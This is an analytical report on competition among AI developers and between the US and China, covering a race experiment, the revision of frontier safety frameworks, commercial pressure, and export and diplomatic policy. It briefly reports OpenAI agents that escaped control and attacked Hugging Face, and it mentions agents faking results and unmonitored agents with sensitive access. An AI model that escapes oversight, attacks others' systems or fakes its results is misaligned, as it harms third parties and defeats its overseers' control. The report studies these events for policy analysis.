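People often chose Unsafe anyway. After the first round, they did so 64.0% of the time in the 10% group, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was negligible (0.03 standard deviations). The 10% group chose Unsafe more often than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. However, the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the analysis allowed for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant.

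Attitudes to risk didn't predict Unsafe choices either. The experiment measured these attitudes before the race by asking participants to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70.

After a competitor chose Unsafe, by contrast, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high as after the competitor chose Safe. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 70%. But the effect depends on the statistical method. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned, which allows some pairs to be more cautious than others, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high when the player's own previous move was Safe, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

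The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. In a simpler analysis of all situations together, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though not significantly. The researchers call their findings on race position and competitors' moves exploratory because they looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed.

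### What the participants can tell us about companies

A £2 prize is a poor stand-in for a company's future. Participants had two minutes to decide and would never meet their competitor again, while executives can take weeks and consult lawyers, engineers and investors. The larger stakes could make companies more careful, but they also make winning more attractive, so it's unclear whether the experiment overstates or understates the effect of competition.

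The rules of the game are a bigger problem. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who was hopelessly behind could choose Unsafe and collect the higher payment each round without risk. Some of the apparent fear of falling behind may just be a sensible response to this rule. In a real catastrophe, the company in second place would suffer too. The setback also never hurt the other player, so the experiment leaves out the hazard externality.

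Participants saw their competitor's choice after every round, but companies can hide their progress. It is therefore most plausible that companies would copy a rival's last move on things they can see, such as release dates and published safety tests. If they do, restraint could spread as well as risk-taking.

Other games come closer to the real number of competitors but have their own problems. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play versions of the same race with up to five players. Adding players didn't consistently make the models more or less likely to choose Unsafe. Models that remembered the rules well could still lose track of the score, so their choices are weak evidence about people. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which people play at least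 four governments or technology companies. The setting is more realistic, but the paper relies on the facilitators' insights, which are more useful for suggesting ideas than for measuring an effect.

Every participant in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment had a competitor and could win the same prize, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would have chosen Unsafe without a race. A version in which both players got half the prize, however far they advanced, would measure this. It would also be a small-scale test of Gan's case without a contest.

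## What competition does to companies' own safety commitments

Most frontier AI developers publish a *safety framework*, a policy that sets out which dangers they test for and which safeguards or delays follow from the results. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, and companies can revise them, so comparing versions is one way to find out which promises lasted as competition grew.

### From a capability test to a decision

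OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. For each danger, OpenAI defines a High and a Critical level of ability. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon.

Before releasing a frontier model, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff must explain how the harm could happen, which safeguards would prevent it and how well they work. The group then recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership can reject that advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.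 The company publishes its test results and reasoning. A model rated Critical needs safeguards even during development, because it could do harm without being released.

The other two leading developers follow similar steps but put different people in charge. The table draws on OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

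| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 (rewrite announced August 2026) | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research, loss of control |
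| Test for going ahead | Do the benefits justify the remaining risk? | Do safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm? | Is the remaining risk acceptable? |
| Who decides | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Disclosure | Risk report every 3–6 months | Results and reasoning for major releases | Aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |

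In all three companies, the final decision depends on how people inside the company interpret words such as "acceptable" or "sufficiently". A safety framework can therefore weaken without anyone changing its text. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, also objects that OpenAI's version covers only dangers the company has named in advance and can measure.

### Clauses about less careful rivals

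All three companies let other developers' weaker safeguards affect their own. OpenAI writes that "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if it can confirm that another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI might release even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas its earlier policy ruled out anything above medium risk.

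Google DeepMind considers how much danger a release would add to that posed by models already available. It reasons that if similar public models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". This is reasonable for misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon will use the least protected model. But once one careless company releases a model with few safeguards, every other company has less reason to protect its own.

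The argument doesn't work for the risk of a company's own agents escaping its control, because another developer's runaway agents don't make that company's agents harmless, and the two dangers add up. Google DeepMind seems to recognise this, since it leaves rivals' models out of the factors it lists for judging safeguards against misalignment. It still considers the security of comparable models when deciding how well to protect its own from theft.

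Anthropic has changed its safety commitments the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry-wide recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

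The gap between what Anthropic recommends for developers and what it promises to do itself is wide at the highest threshold, AI that can automate research. It recommends that developers show that even a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing such a model. For itself, it promises ambitious security projects, full records of its AI development and outside review.

Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop, the least careful ones will set the pace. It says this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up its old promise in anticipation of a problem.

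Three new promises by Anthropic depend on its competitors. If the company has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model that can automate research, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will stop waiting if it loses its lead. The leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly, taking only as many precautions as its lead allows. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match them, delaying if necessary.

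Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors resembles the conditional cooperation that Fudenberg and Koh found could hold, but a single secretive rival would suspend the promise. In a close race with some careless competitors, neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic would still make a significant effort to match a competitor's clearly better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost, though not necessarily by delaying. It also says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

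### Promises added and removed

The revisions of 2025 and 2026 both strengthened and weakened the frameworks. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models able to help state weapons programmes, but dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. That May it decided that the security standard it now uses need not withstand theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model held to that standard. Anthropic explained that it expected misuse to come from users getting around a model's safeguards, and thought few employees could steal a model. The timing suggests that the release date may have driven the decision, but doesn't prove it.

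The February 2026 rewrite replaced fixed lists of future safeguards with a general requirement for strong arguments. It also introduced the risk reports, public safety goals and a plan for outside review. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which generally chooses most of the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

In July, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for automated research. AI no longer crosses the threshold merely by making progress dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools, if overall progress is steady or slowing. There is a case for the change, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. But it may also postpone some of Anthropic's strongest obligations, which apply once the threshold is crossed. These include a compulsory outside review if the public report omits important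 information.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework made self-improvement one of its main dangers and added risks from misaligned models used inside the company. It also removed persuasion and moved nuclear weapons to a list for further research. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows developers' safety practices, judged the new version better than the old one but "underspecified and totally inadequate" (*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*). Whereas OpenAI removed persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it began to track some dangers at an earlier stage and raised its security standard for misuse (Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*).

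Competition clearly influenced Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy, because Anthropic gives it as the reason. Its influence on most of the other changes is inferred. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make promises it won't keep, but worries that other companies will use Anthropic's update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments (GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

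### Astra and the rule to halt development

The hardest test of OpenAI's framework came in August 2026. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model with Critical hacking ability until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical. In addition to the training it paused that summer, it stopped many Astra workloads until it could move them to more secure systems. It let others continue if they met the new requirements. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". By 18 August it was rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

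OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Two days later the company released the model with stronger protections, which it described in its *Safety overview* (2026). In late September it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

OpenAI therefore seems to have released its first Critical model 27 days after the first warning, before it had finished rewriting its rules for such models. It is harder to judge whether the release broke the old rule, because OpenAI described new safeguards and the framework lets the company decide whether they are sufficient. The old rule probably made OpenAI more careful, since the company accepted real delays, but it did not lead to the complete halt that its wording seems to require.

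### How commercial pressure could reach a safety decision

A release date can limit the time available for safety testing. According to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), critics accused OpenAI in April 2025 of running safety tests on earlier versions of models than the ones it released, which OpenAI disputed. In October 2024, Anthropic openly lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced staff to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

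Haste might also explain some of the lapses described in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, though companies without competitors make careless mistakes too. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists among the lapses unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and training that put grading pressure on models' written reasoning, which OpenAI tries to avoid.

Safety work also uses compute that could go into stronger models. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed for the work it monitors. At that rate, a company that monitored all its work would get about 17% less done with the same chips than if it monitored none (1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83). But no public evidence shows a company cutting monitoring because a rival had less of it.

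Companies can also reduce or reorganise their safety staff. Around half of OpenAI's safety-focused employees had left by August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). One of them, Jan Leike, complained that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, so some departures move safety expertise to a competitor. In one week of February 2026, senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, although their reasons varied (Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026)).

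In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, as part of streamlining before the company went public. OpenAI replied that the team still existed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, neither side disputes that senior staff in separate groups now handle biological and cyber risks. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety. The effect on safety is hard to judge, because splitting the work could put experts closer to the models they assess or leave nobody with enough authority to stop a release.

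Even investors without votes, such as Amazon and Google at Anthropic, could press for faster releases by refusing to provide more money. There is no documented case of an investor overruling a safety decision at any of the three companies. Contracts could also add pressure, since a promise to deliver a model by a certain date would make delay expensive. Anthropic requires its Responsible Scaling Officer to check major contracts against its safety policy, which suggests it takes this possibility seriously.

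Employees with shares gain from a successful launch and may lose money by objecting to it. In the clearest documented case, OpenAI used exit agreements until May 2024 that threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI withdrew these terms after they became public. Anthropic now promises not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. Neither step removes the financial interest of staff who stay, though it's hard to know how much this affects their judgement.

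A company's legal form determines whose interests its directors may put first. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by its non-profit foundation. Under commitments to Delaware's attorney general, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. Anthropic's directors must weigh mission and profit together. If comparisons with rivals play a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead despite a risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic only has to inform them of other risk reports.

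Legal control can fail when staff and investors resist it. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and rehired him within days, after most employees had threatened to leave. Fortune (2024) reported that three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. The board lost a struggle for control, but the episode does not show that it was overruled about a particular dangerous model. Anthropic's trust has not yet had a comparable public confrontation with management.

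### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still support "very low". A company that rates its own risk may be tempted to understate it, so it matters whether outsiders can check the reasoning.

METR had checked two earlier Anthropic documents. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy. In May, METR (2026) assessed a section on automated research. Anthropic revised both documents, and METR published an original and an updated review of each.

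Anthropic deserves credit for sharing an unredacted report with an outsider that will publish its opinion. But these reviews of Anthropic's reasoning are months apart, and they don't give METR the power to stop a release. Anthropic also chooses its reviewers, though its policy rules out organisations with a financial interest in the company.

### The OpenAI dismissals

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not describe the violations (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

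The researchers give a different account. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the researchers' letter, removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

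Outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate without seeing the messages. Both could be partly true. Competing companies have good reasons to keep technical details secret, but outside investigations and joint safety work require sharing some of them. A researcher could break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and OpenAI could enforce the rule without intending to punish dissent. Other employees may still be more cautious now about talking to evaluators, which would make outside reviews less informative.

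### The case for a race to the top

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that competition can also improve safety, because a successful company can make responsible practices attractive to others. Amodei asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of some good practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

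Competition for researchers could be a powerful incentive to adopt safety practices, because a few researchers can be worth a great deal to a developer, and copying a rival's safety practice may cost less than losing them. Amodei distinguishes influencing rivals in this way from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But he admits that this influence works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field.

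Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices. He argues that this is a bad trade if even Anthropic's standards are inadequate, especially since a company can also set an example from second place. He adds that job candidates may praise a safety practice because they think it will help them get hired. The evidence from recruitment also comes from Amodei, who has an obvious interest in believing that Anthropic's existence makes AI safer.

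A related claim is that developers should want to reduce cheating even if they care only about revenue, because a business won't keep paying for an agent that fakes its results. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that market forces encourage care when accidents harm a company's customers, but provide too little discipline for catastrophes that mainly harm other people. A customer has little reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to cause a pandemic, because any one purchase barely changes the risk and everyone shares the benefit.

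The July attack illustrates the problem, since Hugging Face suffered most of the harm and OpenAI's customers suffered none. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which could gain from the specialised insurance he recommends, but this part of the argument doesn't depend on insurance.

Trout notes that the benefits of safety research spill over to other companies, which reduces each company's reason to pay for it. This complicates Amodei's argument, because a technique that rivals can copy makes everyone safer but gives its inventor no lasting advantage.

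### Which practices spread

Safety frameworks are the best example of a race to the top. Anthropic was the first company to publish one, in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve. OpenAI acknowledged the influence in its 2025 version, writing that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's and that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to cover.

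Outside assessment has spread too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, covering agents used inside their companies.

Companies publish safety frameworks partly because of regulation, as well as to attract talent and protect their reputations. California and the European Union now have rules on frontier AI, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit them. A company that publishes a framework today may be complying with the law more than following Anthropic's example.

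Weaker promises can spread in the same way. OpenAI added its clause about less careful rivals in April 2025, and Anthropic gave up its unconditional commitment ten months later. There is no evidence that Anthropic copied OpenAI, but any developer that wants to relax its policy can now cite both changes as precedents.

Most of the practices that spread were fairly cheap. OpenAI's monitoring would be a more demanding test of Amodei's argument, because it costs enough to put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors don't do something similar, and much of the benefit goes to people who will never buy an OpenAI product.

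## How rivalry between the United States and China shapes policy on AI

An agreement among American developers to slow down would not bind Chinese ones. Opponents of a slowdown often argue that it would simply hand the lead in AI to China. Their argument needs four claims:

1. The American lead is so short that a slowdown would lose it.
2. The country in the lead gains an advantage too important to give up.
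3. China would keep racing if American companies slowed down.
4. Neither country could verify that the other was keeping to an agreement.

Even if the other three claims were true, the United States would still be ahead after a delay shorter than its lead. If the two countries could verify an agreement, the United States could slow down without guessing what China would do.

### How long the lead is

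At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones, and the leading American companies had stronger models they had not released. Even a short lead can make a large practical difference. If the lead were eight months and task length kept doubling every four months, as METR has measured, American models could complete tasks four times as long as Chinese models could.

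American companies also spend much more. TrendForce's forecast for 2026 implies that ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu will together spend at most about a third as much as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. (The forecast leaves out smaller developers such as DeepSeek.)

The gap in chips seems to be even wider. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese chips were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending the administration's chip policy, so he had a reason to stress China's weakness. But if he is roughly right, it is surprising that Chinese models are only months behind. One reason the gap in models is smaller is that Chinese companies have been able to rent American chips in data centres in other countries, and another may be *distillation*.

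In distillation, a developer trains its model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. This is usually much cheaper than working out independently how to produce such answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials defended it in July as standard practice, according to Reuters (2026) in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed.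 Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

This disagreement matters for the argument about slowing down. If the US official is right, Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so a slowdown in the United States would also leave Chinese developers with weaker models to copy. They could catch up but would find it much harder to overtake. If distillation is only a minor factor, China can make more progress on its own, and a slowdown would cut further into the American lead. The claim that China depends on copying American models is hard to reconcile with the claim that it would race ahead if American companies stopped improving them.

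### What the lead is worth

A lead in AI has some advantages even without superintelligence. Bessent argues that American companies need to stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. This seems plausible, since better models can help defenders find security flaws before attackers do.

It is much less clear that a lead would let one country dominate the other. Rendall and colleagues describe a fear that superintelligence could make an enemy's nuclear weapons useless, either by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a missile defence with no gaps. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because the other side could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

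In 2024 the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should compete fiercely so that it could later "cash in" part of its lead to spend more time on alignment, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Gan give some support to using a lead for alignment work, since a longer lead leaves room for more precautions and even a year's delay can make a catastrophe much less likely.

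But this is an argument for eventually using the lead to slow down, and a government that treats every delay as a defeat will never do so. Rendall and colleagues also object that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They doubt that China would wait quietly while the United States built it, and they warn that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power at home.

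### Whether China would keep racing

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing. They see neither the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race nor signs of a rush in China's public statements and behaviour. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people linked to the United States created and promoted almost all of the story of a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would benefit from policies meant to win a race.

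China officially favours cooperation on AI. In May 2026 its foreign ministry said that the two countries "need to work together" to develop AI and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in November President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control. Both presidents nevertheless rebuffed the American industry's calls for a slower pace, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

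China's purchases of chips are also hard to interpret. According to Bessent, Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced American chips they can buy under licence, because they are trying to build up a domestic supply. A country desperate to reach superintelligence first would probably buy every good chip it could get, but one preparing for a long contest might accept slower progress now to avoid depending on its rival.

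None of this shows what China would do if American companies slowed down. It might take the lead, or it might feel less pressure to hurry. Its present behaviour makes the second more realistic than people usually argue, but I'd be reluctant to rely on public statements that China could break without consequence.

### Whether the two countries could verify a deal

A slowdown would be easier to verify as long as training the best models still requires huge numbers of advanced chips. Large data centres are hard to hide, and a large share of those chips comes from Taiwan. Inspectors could in principle track the chips and check how companies use them.

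An agreement to limit AI would require the United States and China to accept intrusive inspections, and AI is much harder to count than missiles. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run, so a deal based on monitoring chips might work for some years and then fail. That would still leave time for safety research, which is the purpose of several proposals for international limits. Neither government has seriously tried verification, so it is too early to call it impossible.

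### What Washington does to stay ahead

The White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025) promises to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". It tells federal agencies to look for rules that hold back AI and to consider states' AI laws when awarding AI-related funds. It also recommends government tests of frontier models for national security risks and research into controlling AI systems, but most of the plan is about building and selling AI faster.

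Data centres need permits and electricity, so the plan recommends exempting many of them from detailed environmental review, opening federal land to them and keeping existing power plants from closing too early. On the day the plan was released, Trump also ordered faster federal permits for AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. By September 2026, however, many communities were trying to block data centres and politicians in both parties were distancing themselves from the projects, although Trump still supported them (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

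The US government can also help American developers by buying from them and excluding their rivals. The Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025. In autumn 2026 the government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026).

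The United States uses export controls to slow China's development of AI. The Commerce Department requires licences for selling advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could get around this by renting the chips from a data centre abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets such rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies that are based in China or have a Chinese parent. To stop buyers from passing chips on to China, the rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Qualifying American companies operating in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

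If US export controls on chips work, they extend the American lead, which could make it easier for the United States to slow down. But the controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, and once it can, the United States will be less able to influence or monitor China's chip supply. US policy has also been inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government determined to win a race would hardly have allowed sales of H200 chips to its main competitor.

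### How Trump answered the calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Musk and Altman publicly agreed. When reporters asked Trump about the call the next day, he said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. He said the government could "put guardrails" on AI but gave no details, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who predicted "things that won't happen". Trump's allies also dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

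Trump also suggested that winning the race would help to deal with the risks. A lead over China could help against Chinese cyberattacks or weapons, but it does not keep American models under control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's, and they escaped while the United States was ahead.

Competition with China is also a weak argument against many safety rules, since measures such as a requirement to report serious incidents would hardly slow a developer down. Yet officials have used it to oppose regulation in general. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation when he met Xi in the Chinese city of Shenzhen in November. In the spring, he had postponed his own order on voluntary government vetting for a similar reason, although such vetting would delay a release by a month at most.

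### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government has also put direct pressure on an AI developer, Anthropic. The Defense Department's negotiations with the company failed because it refused to allow fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government labelled the company a supply chain risk. The label lets the Pentagon remove Anthropic's model, Claude, from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department.

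The Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's views on the use of AI. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent it from performing national security tasks the department considered authorised. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

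The company kept its conditions. Its contract was tiny compared with its revenue, so it could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. A smaller developer, or one that depended more on defence contractors, might have given in.

The dispute is only indirect evidence about pressure to race, because it concerned what the military could do with Claude rather than how quickly Anthropic developed it. Still, the appeals court's reasoning could affect other developers. Safety work often involves training a model to refuse certain requests, and the court accepted a developer's power to do this as a reason to treat the developer as a security risk. A developer that wants military contracts now has a reason to promise fewer restrictions.

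### Why a race could endanger both countries

People who argue for racing China to superintelligence usually consider the danger of losing but overlook the danger of taking part. The simplest problem, which Rendall and colleagues raise first, is that the United States might lose. If China is not already racing, the United States could provoke it into starting and so create the competition that American policymakers fear.

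A race could also make war more likely. Faster military AI leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a country that is falling behind might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. Because nobody can measure AI power precisely, both sides might expect to win a war. A country that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, and competition over Taiwan's chip factories adds to the danger. But Rendall and colleagues acknowledge reasons to doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over its AI programme. One is that leaders may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives.

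The third danger is that either country loses control of its AI. A race takes time and researchers away from alignment, encourages secrecy and makes joint safety research harder. As with companies, the more optimistic government may go ahead, and if it is wrong, both countries would suffer.

This is a strong argument for the United States and China to slow down together, but a weaker one for the United States to slow down alone, since a determined Chinese programme could still cause a catastrophe. The United States could take some measures without losing its lead, however. For example, it could share alignment methods with China, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. It did something similar during the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

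### The September state visit and its follow-up

Early talks between the United States and China on AI made little progress. When officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold a new dialogue. Its first session took place that September as part of the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

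Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed to continue their dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The agreement did not limit how fast either country could develop AI.

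If agents like those in July attacked computers in the other country, a quick warning through an incident channel might stop the victim from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. But by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government also can't warn its rival about an incident it doesn't know about, and OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

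Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to Bessent. He said no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The agreement addresses one way Rendall and colleagues think a race could lead to war, but Bessent did not describe any way to check compliance. Washington's new restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect the same day.

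## How companies lobby: information, access and personnel

AI companies also make the argument about China to lawmakers, among many other arguments. Lobbying means trying to influence government decisions, mostly by talking to lawmakers, officials and their staff. Social scientists disagree about how it works, and their theories imply different answers about what AI companies can gain from it.

### Two theories of influence

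In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Governments, unlike companies, can force people to pay money or stop doing something. An industry can use this power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for its product or fix prices. Stigler thought industries often prefer keeping competitors out to receiving cash, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy.

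One of his examples is American trucking in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks and every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, which trucks could not yet do well.

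Voters let this happen because each of them loses too little to organise against it, while a few producers each have a lot to gain. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson. Most people now call the result *regulatory capture*. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used that phrase in his article.

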